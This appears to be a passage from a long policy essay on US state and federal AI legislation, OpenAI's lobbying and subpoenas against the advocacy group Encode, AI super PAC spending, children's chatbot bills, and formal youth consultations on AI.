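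TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards for what counts as safe. This is a reasonable worry, but Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, pointed out that auditors only check whether a company follows its own plan. A company could follow a poor plan perfectly and still release something dangerous.

The legislators behind these laws don't think they are enough. In September 2026, Gounardes, Bores and colleagues (2026), in *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*, asked AI developers to agree among themselves to limit the pace of development, with outside verification. The five signatories, who included Wiener and Didech, wrote that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could currently act.

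### How much credit does Encode deserve?

Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Revanur for 80,000 Hours, suggested that SB 53 was an easier win. It was much weaker than SB 1047, and new reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, had since made politicians more worried about AI. Revanur agreed that these were fair criticisms and that SB 53 "wasn't an against-all-odds victory".

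Her defence is that the vetoed bill made the second one possible. Encode and its partners had already won over trade unions and Hollywood actors, built a working relationship with Wiener's office and made legislators familiar with the idea of regulating frontier AI. The fight also got Newsom's attention, and the experts he convened afterwards supplied most of the content of SB 53.

That last step is the strongest part of her case, since Newsom is unlikely to have asked for the report when he did without a bill to veto. But it is a better argument for the importance of SB 1047 than for that of Encode. Wiener was interested before any co-sponsor joined him, and Encode was one of three co-sponsors. Calvin worked on the bill for one of the other two, so some of the experience Encode now draws on came from another organization.

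The internal-use clause is more specific, and securing it would be a substantial achievement for a small group. The evidence for Encode's part in it is Revanur's own account, which is plausible because she could describe what industry wanted to remove. But the other co-sponsors presumably argued for the clause too, and Wiener had to agree to keep it.

Qureshi also asked whether a weak law in California might have lowered the standard for everyone else. Revanur cited Illinois, whose legislature had passed the audit requirement the day before. That shows later states can do more. New York fits her answer less well, because legislators there had passed a stricter bill and then accepted something close to California's. Without SB 53, Hochul might have signed a stronger law, or she might have vetoed the bill because she had no model to copy.

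Revanur thinks the main benefit of these laws is that state governments are learning to regulate AI and could act quickly if Congress doesn't. She doesn't claim that the laws' immediate effects are large. Opinion has kept moving since. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that, under a voluntary agreement, a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. A year earlier, the co-sponsors couldn't get audits through the California legislature.

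Signs that the generational argument persuaded anyone are harder to find. At the Illinois signing, Pritzker talked about special interests and costs to ordinary people, and Didech talked about mass shootings and attacks on water systems. None of these concerns depends on how long a person has left to live. Encode seems to have helped with frontier AI laws mostly by providing expertise and allies, which legislators could use without accepting that the young have the greatest stake.

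### The fight over state laws

A federal ban on state AI regulation would endanger all of these laws. The House voted for a ten-year ban in May 2025, as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. Senate rules require such a bill to concern the budget, so senators made the ban a condition for receiving part of a new $500 million fund. Encode AI (2025) warned that a state taking any of this money could also put at risk its share of an existing $42.5 billion broadband programme.

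More than 140 organisations joined the letter from Encode and its allies opposing the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, shared the letter and mentioned the high-school students who knew a victim of AI-generated sexual images. She then reached a compromise with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate. The compromise would have cut the ban to five years and exempted some state laws, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*.

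The exemptions may not have protected much. In an essay for Common Sense Media, Samara Gorton, a young New Yorker, warned that companies could challenge state laws as "undue or disproportionate burdens" on AI. Any law regulating AI companions burdens them in some way, so companies would have had room to make that argument in court.

Blackburn abandoned the deal within days, saying it could let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", as MeriTalk reported in *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill*. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium. Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, cast the only vote to keep it, according to Reuters' *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025).

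The margin of the vote to remove the moratorium makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Cruz himself voted for removal once he had lost, and presumably other senators also saw no reason to defend the moratorium. Blackburn accepted preemption in principle, but she wanted Congress to pass its own protections for children and privacy first, and said that those should override state law.

The youth groups' influence is hard to judge. Blackburn found their letter useful, and its signatories showed that opposition came from supporters of both parties. But 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general had also objected, and Blackburn had her own reasons to worry about Nashville's musicians. The coalition was probably one of several reasons the compromise became untenable.

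Republicans soon tried again to stop states from enforcing AI laws. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that they were circulating new wording, which the White House wanted to put into the annual defence bill. That attempt failed too, and in December Trump issued an executive order telling the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, states with "onerous" laws could also lose some broadband money.

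Trump argues that a clutter of state rules would hold back an industry that is spending trillions of dollars and racing China. But the White House said it wouldn't target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

The complaint about conflicting rules is partly justified. When the Senate removed the moratorium, nearly 100 state AI laws stayed in force and nearly 1,000 more proposals were pending, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. A small company that sells hiring software in thirty states could struggle to keep up. But the complaint is weaker for frontier AI. The lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe a growing "patchwork" in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety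 Law* (2026) finds that all three state laws follow the same basic template. The laws also apply mainly to very large companies, which can afford lawyers. Illinois evidently sees some merit in uniform rules, since SB 315 stops its own cities from regulating AI.

There is less evidence about lost innovation. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan (2026) says California has "debunked" the argument about China, because leading AI companies are still there. Her claim is too strong, since SB 53 had been in force for only eleven months when she wrote, and a law that mostly requires companies to publish documents was never likely to drive them away. Her example is weak evidence of what stricter rules would do.

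In June 2026 Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed a narrower preemption of state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered their draft, which a safety group criticised for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The resulting bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about risks, third-party audits and incident reporting. It left state laws that protect minors in place.

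This was the kind of narrow version most likely to split the coalition, since it barred states from legislating on the main subjects of SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois act. The coalition's members didn't have to choose, because in November Trahan published a revised bill that sets a minimum standard and lets states go beyond it.

A Senate draft bill would have let the federal government block dangerous models and made developers legally responsible for taking care, but it would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Revanur had told 80,000 Hours that opponents of preemption would negotiate only if Congress offered something stronger than the states already had. Such a bill might have met her condition on catastrophic risk while leaving the singers and parents with less protection.

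As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed any law overriding state AI laws. None of the three serious federal bills on frontier AI would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January, but they lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a Trump veto.

In the meantime, state laws remain open to federal challenge. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the privacy group EPIC denies the agency has this power, and that no court has yet settled the matter. Colorado replaced its act with a weaker law in May, after Elon Musk's company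 xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. The administration can evidently get a state law changed without winning in court if the state chooses not to fight the case.

### Children and chatbots

Politicians agree more easily on issues involving children. The GUARD Act has sponsors from both parties in each chamber: Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in the Senate, and Blake Moore and Valerie Foushee in the House. It would ban AI companions for minors, require every chatbot to disclose that it isn't human, and prohibit them from posing as licensed professionals. Companies could face criminal penalties if they let minors use companions that produce sexual content.

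Rep. Valerie Foushee's position goes further than her bill. According to her office, she said that people under 18 "should not be able to interact with AI chatbots" at all, which would rule out homework tutors as well as romantic companions. Moore's reason was that children need to develop through real relationships. The bill doesn't appear to have reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

The Youth AI Privacy Act, which Massachusetts Democrat Ed Markey introduced in March 2026, would let minors keep using chatbots but change how the chatbots work. Companies would have to remind young users repeatedly that they are talking to a machine, stop sending notifications that draw them back, and limit what the chatbot remembers from earlier conversations. The memory limit is meant to make it harder for a chatbot to build an intimate relationship over months. The bill would also ban advertising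 to minors in chatbots and training models on their data. If a child mentioned suicide, the chatbot would have to offer crisis resources and alert parents who had linked their accounts.

The Senate Commerce Committee approved the Youth AI Privacy Act unanimously on 5 August. To win that vote, senators weakened some provisions and removed the private right of action, which would have let families sue companies for breaking the law, according to EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026). Losing that right is serious because enforcement would probably depend on whether a government agency has the staff and the will to bring a case. The bill still needs to pass both chambers.

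Both bills raise the problem of how a company knows who is a child. EFF argues that special rules for minors will push companies to collect identity documents or face scans from everyone, including adults, and that it would be better to give all users the same privacy. Other critics of Markey's bill worry that, because it doesn't require age checks, a company could claim not to know that a user was 13.

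Public Knowledge, a digital rights group that supports the bill, says the bill deliberately leaves out age checks. It notes in Straight Arrow's *The privacy paradox* that federal courts have struck down similar child-safety laws because mandatory age checks violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In 2025 the Supreme Court let Texas require age checks for pornographic websites, but requiring them for a chatbot that helps with algebra is very different. The GUARD Act is more vulnerable to this objection because its ban depends on age checks. The same committee also approved the CHATBOT Act, which would require verified parental consent before a teenager could open an account.

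In October 2025, Newsom signed a California law that requires companion chatbots to have safeguards against encouraging suicide. He vetoed a stricter bill, saying it might lead to a total ban on minors using these products. Much like Markey, he wanted to make chatbots safer for teenagers without barring teenagers from using them.

Legislators talk about young people far more readily here than in debates about frontier models. Markey wants companies to "prioritize kids over their bottom line", and Foushee calls children the top priority. But these are appeals to protect a vulnerable age group, which a politician can make without consulting anyone under 18 or arguing that young people have had too little say.

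### An old Congress

Revanur's complaint in 2023 that Congress was very old and out of touch with technology has some support. When the present Congress began in January 2025, the median age was about 58 in the House and 65 in the Senate. *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026) reports that more than two dozen members of Congress and governors said they had never or hardly ever used AI. Roger Wicker, who is 75 and chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, said "Heavens no." Rosa DeLauro, 83, the senior Democrat on the House committee that controls spending, said she needed a "primer on AI".

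One House Democrat called it absurd for people who don't regularly use AI to oversee it. Frank Pallone, a 74-year-old Democrat, replied through a spokesman that nobody needs to take heroin to know it should be regulated. He is right that legislators can rely on research and expert advice, as they do with medicines and aircraft. Still, using ChatGPT did more to change Revanur's mind than any argument had. Someone who last saw a chatbot in 2023 could easily underestimate what current ones can do.

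Age is a poor guide to which legislators take AI seriously, though. Don Beyer, who is 76, went back to university for a master's degree in machine learning and helped write the SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the three federal bills. Markey is 80. John Hickenlooper, 74, says he uses AI for everything, while Mike Johnson, the 54-year-old Speaker of the House, said in late 2025 that he didn't think he had ever used it. A younger Congress would probably know the technology better on average, but it wouldn't necessarily want stricter rules.

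Congress may get younger. In October 2026, Future Caucus, which supports younger legislators of both parties, pointed to a rise in younger candidates. But new members usually wait a long time for real power, because seniority counts heavily when parties choose committee leaders. Pallone had been in the House for 26 years when he became the senior Democrat on Energy and Commerce, the committee that handles much of the legislation on AI. He told Axios that he didn't think he had ever used AI. He would normally be next in line to chair the committee when Democrats take over the House in January.

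## How have AI companies responded?

AI companies have lobbied against the campaigners' bills, put legal pressure on the campaigners, negotiated with them and sponsored youth work of their own. OpenAI did all four between August 2025 and June 2026, so its attitude is hard to call either friendly or hostile.

### Opposition

Companies often oppose a bill by proposing an amendment to it. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) describes a letter that OpenAI sent to Governor Newsom's office in 2025, while legislators were still negotiating SB 53. The company wanted California to treat developers as compliant with the state's rules if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined an international framework such as the EU's code of practice on AI.

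There is a reasonable case for this change, since a company that has written a safety plan for European regulators may not become any safer by writing another for California. But OpenAI had already signed the European code and was already testing models with a federal agency, as its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later said in its defence, so it would probably have met the condition from the first day. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, thought the change could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from the law's main requirements. The final law contains no exemption that broad.

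Kwon denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 and said it had only commented on how to harmonise the bill with other standards. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that the company had "worked to improve" the bill. Calvin says he "literally laughed out loud" at that claim. Revanur says OpenAI had dropped its formal opposition but kept lobbying against the bill in private. The letter fits her account better than Kwon's.

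Companies can also oppose a bill through trade associations rather than in their own names. In May 2026 Chamber of Progress, whose partners include Google, Apple and Amazon, urged Illinois legislators to oppose SB 315, according to Anintent.

### The subpoena

The best-known clash began with Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit company. Musk co-founded OpenAI as a non-profit and now runs a competitor. Around the start of 2025, Encode filed an amicus brief, a court submission from someone who isn't a party to the case, supporting some of his arguments. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that Encode was worried about how the board would govern the new company and how much the non-profit foundation would receive, and thought the plan contradicted OpenAI's founding charter.

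In August 2025, when SB 53 was close to its final votes, OpenAI responded with two subpoenas (legal demands for evidence), one to Encode and one to Calvin personally, Krietzberg (2025) reports in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*. A sheriff's deputy brought the papers to Calvin's home on a Tuesday evening as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Calvin waited until October, after Newsom had signed the bill, to tell the full story because he didn't want a fight between Encode and OpenAI to distract from the bill.

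Kwon then published the nine demands, which Zvi reproduces. Most were about Musk. OpenAI wanted documents on any part he had played in founding Encode, funding it or coordinating its work, and on an attempt to buy OpenAI in February 2025. Three demands went well beyond him:

- the source, amount and date of all Encode's funding
- all documents about OpenAI's governance or structure
- all documents about SB 53 or its potential effect on OpenAI

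The last of these would have covered Calvin's private messages to the legislators who were negotiating the bill.

Kwon defended the subpoena by saying that a safety group with undisclosed funders had sided with Musk, which "raises legitimate questions about what is going on". He called it "a routine step in litigation" and said that lawyers normally ask for "all" documents and then negotiate. He also said that the firm delivering the papers had phoned Calvin to arrange a time, so the visit shouldn't have surprised Calvin. Calvin believed that OpenAI had used the Musk case as a pretext "to intimidate their critics". He conceded that a subpoena to Encode's office about Musk might have been in good faith, but wrote that the rest was "not normal".

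Kwon has a point about the money, because Encode chose to enter the case and a company may fairly ask whether its opponent is funding an apparently independent supporter. American lawyers also often start with very broad demands. But neither point explains why OpenAI needed everything Encode had written about a California bill, when it had no evidence that Musk was behind it.

The subpoena sent to the Midas Project, another small watchdog, is even harder to explain. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, says that neither he nor his organisation was involved in the lawsuit, yet OpenAI demanded all their documents and messages about OpenAI's restructuring. Kwon replied that the group had campaigned in support of Musk's position. Johnston said that if OpenAI had asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". OpenAI could have asked for much less if it only wanted to trace Musk's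 money, though this doesn't prove that it meant to frighten anyone.

Some of the criticism came from inside OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote in a personal capacity that he was possibly risking his career by saying "this doesn't seem great". He agreed that Musk was out to get the company but didn't want it to become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Helen Toner, a former board member, praised some of OpenAI's safety work but condemned the "dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in its policy work. Steven Adler, a former employee, suspected that almost nobody at the company had known.

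Encode handed over nothing. Calvin says its lawyers objected and OpenAI never replied. Kwon says the lawyers denied having some of the material and refused to respond about the rest. "Discovery is now closed, and that's that," Kwon wrote, meaning the period for gathering evidence had ended. OpenAI completed its restructuring later that month.

The subpoena produced no documents and didn't stop the bill, but it still strained an organisation with three full-time employees. Calvin called it the most stressful period of his professional life. Revanur says Encode had to worry that its conversations with legislators would leak. Legislators will probably send fewer messages to an advocacy group if they think the company their bill would regulate might see them. But Calvin's thread drew about six million views, and Revanur took the episode as proof that Encode was "playing in the big leagues".

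Encode ended the dispute with a gentle statement. It called OpenAI's concerns about collusion reasonable, described the company as wanting "to be a force for good", and said that people had "criticized [it] disproportionately". It also said that OpenAI had fallen well below the standards it should hold itself to. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Revanur, suggested that Encode had been trying to appease the company. Revanur answered that Encode would meet OpenAI's lobbyists over every state bill and needed to be able to work with them.

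As a lobbying group with negotiations to protect, Encode had a sensible reason to be polite. But it could have been polite without saying that a company which had just demanded its private messages received too much criticism. A network of student volunteers with no such negotiations could have stayed angry more easily.

### Election money

The industry's largest effort to influence AI policy through elections is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million, and it wants light regulation and the federal preemption that Encode's coalition exists to stop. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife, Anna (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest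 general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic also gave millions to a non-profit associated with Public First, on condition that none of the money was spent on elections. The condition offers some assurance, but the gift can still free up money that the non-profit would otherwise have spent on its other work.

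The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the assembly member who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan in 2026. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary and Public First spent about $15 million for him. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts the support at $19 million, counting several pro-safety groups. Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June, 35% to 39% with 85% of the vote counted (*Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler*, Washington Examiner, 2026).

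Leading the Future could claim only a limited success from the defeat of its target, Bores, because Lasher was already the favourite and had $10 million of help from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue much the same regulation as Bores. On election night he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." The result was worse for Public First, whose side lost despite outspending the other side by about two to one.

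Such spending may be aimed less at voters than at other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who runs Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that it is partly meant to signal to legislators that they can expect to become targets if they push for regulation without the industry's input. Before the vote, Bores warned that the adverts would deter other legislators, Newsday reported. There is little sign of this in the states. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 almost unanimously in May, while the campaign against Bores was still under way. Bores later told The Intercept that the money "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The effect is harder to tell in Congress, where inaction could reflect either fear or the usual slow pace of legislating.

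Both networks were more cautious in the general election. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most Leading the Future spent on a close race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans either network backed in the closest races also lost, but Democrats generally did well that year.

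In May Revanur had told 80,000 Hours that super PACs spending against regulation looked more and more like a "paper tiger". She compared them with Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC with overlapping donors and advisers, which had backed winners about 90% of the time in 2024. She argued that money is powerful when voters aren't paying attention, as with crypto, but much weaker when they are already angry, as with AI.

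White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, offers a more mundane explanation for Fairshake's record: it spreads small sums among candidates who are going to win anyway. In 2026 it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A high win rate is therefore very weak evidence of whether political money works, for crypto or for AI.

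Some of the people closest to AI political spending have lost faith in it. Brockman told OpenAI's staff in June that he had no plans to make a second $25 million donation to the super PAC and felt "terrible" that it kept reflecting on the company (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). In July a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

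The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in political donations from AI companies, executives and investors ahead of the midterms. The watchdog objects to such giving whichever side benefits, because it lets a few people with a commercial interest in the rules help choose who writes them. This is awkward for safety campaigners, since the money behind Bores came partly from people linked to Anthropic. Encode doesn't accept corporate donations, but its bills would still benefit if such money elected sympathetic legislators. Encode has nothing comparable to spend, having reported $50,000 a quarter for federal lobbying in 2025. At that rate, the sum that Leading the Future spent against Bores would last it about forty years.

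### OpenAI's change in Illinois

In April 2026 OpenAI was supporting an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have shielded AI developers from liability for catastrophic harm if they met certain conditions. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, told Fortune (2026) that the conditions were "very weak" and that companies would get "near total protection" in exchange. OpenAI said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses have the technology.

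By late May OpenAI was endorsing SB 315, the audit bill that Governor Pritzker later signed. Lehane called the blanket support for SB 3444 an oversight and said the liability shield had never reflected OpenAI's position, according to Clawdbytes (2026), a site that summarises AI news. His account is hard to reconcile with the reasons OpenAI gave for supporting SB 3444 a few weeks earlier.

Revanur offers three explanations for the change. First, OpenAI's researchers had begun to notice and complain about what its lobbyists were doing. Second, pressure from outside groups was having some effect, perhaps helped by Encode's reputation as a good-faith critic. Third, the company could see that attacking all regulation was failing and that politicians angrier than Bores were coming. She does not credit the change entirely to Encode's relationship with OpenAI.

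A less flattering possibility is that OpenAI wants uniform rules and no longer expects Congress to pass them soon. Lehane told WIRED that the company's policy was now to get a series of similar state laws passed, according to *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*, Askhoma's copy of the WIRED report. The law firm Crowell & Moring concludes in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* that California, New York and Illinois have effectively created a national standard. A company that already publishes safety plans and can afford auditors loses little when the law requires its rivals to publish plans and hire auditors too.

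This explanation also fits OpenAI's earlier behaviour. In its 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI asked for fewer separate standards, so it may have changed its approach more than its aim. But a desire for uniform rules doesn't alone explain why it accepted third-party audits, which Qureshi says it had opposed during the negotiations over SB 53. Public and internal pressure explains that better. Both motives probably played a part, and OpenAI's response to a bill that made developers pay for catastrophic harm would be a much better test of how far it has moved.

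### Company-backed youth work

Companies also pay for research, grants and programmes about young people and AI. Google has funded a programme at DoSomething, an American non-profit that gets young people involved in volunteering and campaigns. In Britain, Google worked with the youth consultancy Livity on a survey of more than 6,000 teenagers. Google's *Read The Future Report, our research elevating teen voices across the UK* reports that 74% used AI several times a week for learning or creativity, and 76% regularly considered whether information was trustworthy. Google describes a generation thinking "critically and enthusiastically" about technology.

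Google also invited outside experts to comment. One of them, Dan Lawes, runs My Life My Say, a British charity that encourages young people to take part in politics. In *The Future Report*, he wrote that young people should be involved in designing and governing AI, not just use it (Lawes, 2026). Encode and Design It For Us have made a similar demand for years. Google published his comments two weeks after the trade group Chamber of Progress asked Illinois to reject outside audits of frontier developers. Google doesn't control everything the group does, but the contrast suggests which kinds of governance a company is comfortable with.

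OpenAI went further that month, just before the G7 summit in France. Its *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* called for an international institute on youth AI safety, or for an existing national institute to take on that role. It also set out nine principles. It said companies should work out which users are minors and give them stronger protections, assess the risks and benefits to young people every year, and have procedures for dangers such as self-harm and grooming. OpenAI also wanted better parental controls, a ban on selling minors' data, AI that supports human relationships without replacing them, and independent audits backed by government enforcement.

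These are serious proposals, and some are close to what the Young People's Alliance and Senator Markey want. But the nine principles don't mention catastrophic risk, loss of control or slower development. OpenAI compares access to safe AI with the spread of literacy in the twentieth century. It is making the optimistic half of the generational argument, which treats faster adoption as something young people need.

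| | Protecting young users | Catastrophic risk | Slower development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's summary of its UK survey | Trust, learning and creativity | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's youth safety principles | Age estimation, parental controls, audits | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Encode's AI 2030 | Opt-outs from chatbots and targeting algorithms | Tests, tracking of large models, a global authority | No general pause |

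The companies have a good answer to part of this criticism. A statement on young users doesn't have to cover every danger, and OpenAI addresses catastrophic risk elsewhere, including by supporting SB 315. Teenagers' present problems are real, and an institute devoted to them could collect evidence that governments lack. Companies also have money and data on how young people use their products, and few youth organisations have either. Encode's AI 2030 didn't ask for a general pause, so the campaigners can hardly blame companies for not offering one.

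Critics worry that company sponsorship narrows the agenda, as foundation grants can. Developers can easily partner with an organisation that teaches AI literacy or studies parental controls, but not with one that wants to stop them from training their next model. Officials looking for a youth representative may then find the AI literacy group more easily.

OpenAI's grants are consistent with this worry. It lists support for an AI-based mental health and wellbeing platform for Italian teenagers, a UN centre that promotes AI literacy among teachers, and work on checking users' ages. These projects are worthwhile, but none of them would restrict how OpenAI builds frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation also supports a youth AI safety institute at Common Sense Media, which has campaigned against preemption alongside Encode. This case will be more informative, because Common Sense had strong views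 on regulation before it received the money. If it becomes noticeably quieter about OpenAI, the worry will seem much more justified.

There is little evidence of narrowing so far. Wilton Park's *Young people's trust and participation* reports that young people at a British conference in April 2026 complained that technology companies didn't consult them on safety, which suggests too little contact with companies rather than too much. Sponsored projects also have an ordinary reason to concentrate on schoolwork, privacy and wellbeing, since many teenagers care more about these things than about extinction.

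### The case against banning AI companions

The industry's side also argues from the interests of the young. *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* made this argument in November 2025, when Congress was considering the GUARD Act and a similar bill. Its publisher, ITIF, is a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology and has large technology companies among its supporters.

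ITIF accepts that badly designed companions can encourage unhealthy attachment, but it objects that a ban would also take away the good ones, which could offer support at any hour, patient tutoring, and practice at social skills. It describes companions as a possible "safe forum" for exploring parts of their personality that people find hard to express in real life. A gay teenager with hostile parents might value that a great deal. ITIF adds that 72% of young people have tried a companion and that most see it as a tool rather than a friend.

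Like EFF, ITIF worries that checking everyone's age would harm privacy. It also objects that legislators define AI companions so loosely that one bill would have covered ChatGPT, Claude and Siri. It would prefer more openness about the conversations companions might have, and better parental controls.

Supporters of a ban can reply that most of these benefits depend on companions being safe, and the dispute is over whether safe companions exist for teenagers. ITIF gives no evidence that companions improve young people's mental health. Its 72% figure matches a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, which concluded that nobody under 18 should use companions. Isolated teenagers would gain the most from a good companion, but they are also in the most danger from one that handles a crisis badly.

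Parental controls depend on attentive parents whom the child can trust, so they are weak protection for children without such parents. OpenAI writes that responsibility for safety "should not fall primarily on parents or young people themselves". It also wants companies to estimate users' ages, so the industry doesn't agree about relying on parents. Estimating age from behaviour is less intrusive than demanding a passport, but it will sometimes treat adults as children.

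The complaint about loose definitions is a fair criticism of the drafting, but a narrow definition could exclude ChatGPT, the subject of the August 2025 lawsuit. ITIF's objections are strongest against a complete ban and much weaker against design rules, which would still let teenagers use the products. Character.AI, one of the largest companion companies, was facing lawsuits from bereaved families and acted before Congress decided. In autumn 2025 it announced that it would stop under-18s from chatting with its characters.

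## What do young people recommend when they are formally consulted?

Since late 2025, several organisations have asked teenagers and young adults what they want done about AI. The answers are mostly about schoolwork, chatbots and personal data. Catastrophic risk hardly comes up, but the organisers usually chose the subject in advance and never chose that one.

### A right to be heard

Article 12 of the 1989 UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives every child who can form a view the right to express it freely in all matters that affect the child. Governments must give that view "due weight" according to the child's age and maturity. This is weaker than a vote, because a minister can listen carefully to a group of 14-year-olds, do something else for good reasons, and still comply.

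In 2021 the UN committee that monitors the convention told governments to involve children when they make policy on the digital world. Its guidance is authoritative but not binding. The convention covers only people under 18, and the United States has signed but never ratified it. So Article 12 supports the complaint that the young have had too little say, but mainly for children, and not in the United States, where most of the campaigners live.

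It is easy to hold a hearing that changes nothing. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US housing department on public participation, published *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* to tell such hearings from real influence. It has eight rungs:

| Rungs, from the bottom | Arnstein's name for them | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation, therapy | Nonparticipation | Officials try to manage people's opinions |
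| Informing, consultation, placation | Tokenism | People may speak but can't make anyone act |
| Partnership, delegated power, citizen control | Citizen power | People share the decision or make it themselves |

The psychologist Roger Hart adapted the ladder for children in a 1992 essay for UNICEF, the UN children's agency. His three lowest rungs are manipulation, decoration and tokenism. Children are decoration when adults put them in campaign T-shirts without explaining the cause. In his version of tokenism, children appear to have a voice but get little choice about the subject and little chance to form their own opinions. The five rungs above these are real participation, and at the top one children start a project and share the decisions with adults.

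Consultation is tokenism on Arnstein's ladder unless some power comes with it, while Hart's ladder allows it if the children understand the process and adults take their views seriously. Hart's standard is closer to Article 12, which gives children a right to be heard but no power. Arnstein's seems fairer for people in their twenties, who are adults with the same political rights as anyone else.

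### Who took part

Gen(Z)AI, a Canadian youth assembly run by researchers at McGill and Simon Fraser universities, is the most careful of the recent exercises. The researchers advertised for participants across the country, then drew about 100 by lottery, adjusted to match Canada's geography, languages and population (Hayes, Linley-Mota and colleagues, *Gen(Z)AI*, 2026). The participants were 17 to 23, so most were too old to be covered by Article 12.

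The participants met in four forums between November 2025 and March 2026. The Toronto forum discussed chatbots, Montreal the reliability of information, Vancouver data privacy, and Halifax age checks. Each forum began with a day of online talks by experts, followed by two days in person. In groups of five to seven, participants listed their values and worries and drafted recommendations. The full forum then revised the drafts and voted on them. A recommendation needed 90% support to pass, and 17 did.

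Each forum had only 23 to 27 members, so 90 per cent agreement means that about two dozen people supported each recommendation. The choice of experts may also have affected the results. Three of the four who briefed the Toronto forum run organisations concerned with technology's harms, and one of those organisations has helped families to sue chatbot companies. The organisers also gave participants a briefing pack that took no position, but a forum that had heard from a chatbot developer might have made milder recommendations.

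After each forum, the organisers put its recommendations on a website where other people could rank them, vote on them and propose changes. Thousands took part, and support for the recommendations was strong, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Gen(Z)AI* and the organisers' later summary. Because these people chose to visit the site, their votes are weaker evidence of what young Canadians think than the views of participants chosen by lottery.

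In July 2026, 98 high-school students from all 50 states spent three days in a replica of the Senate chamber in Boston, writing rules for AI in schools. School leaders had handpicked them, according to NPR's *Congress hasn't passed AI rules for schools* (2026). The hosts included an association of school superintendents and Day of AI, a non-profit that provides schools with AI lessons. Students sent in proposals beforehand, staff combined them into a draft, and subcommittees debated it. The students passed the final version 82 to 16.

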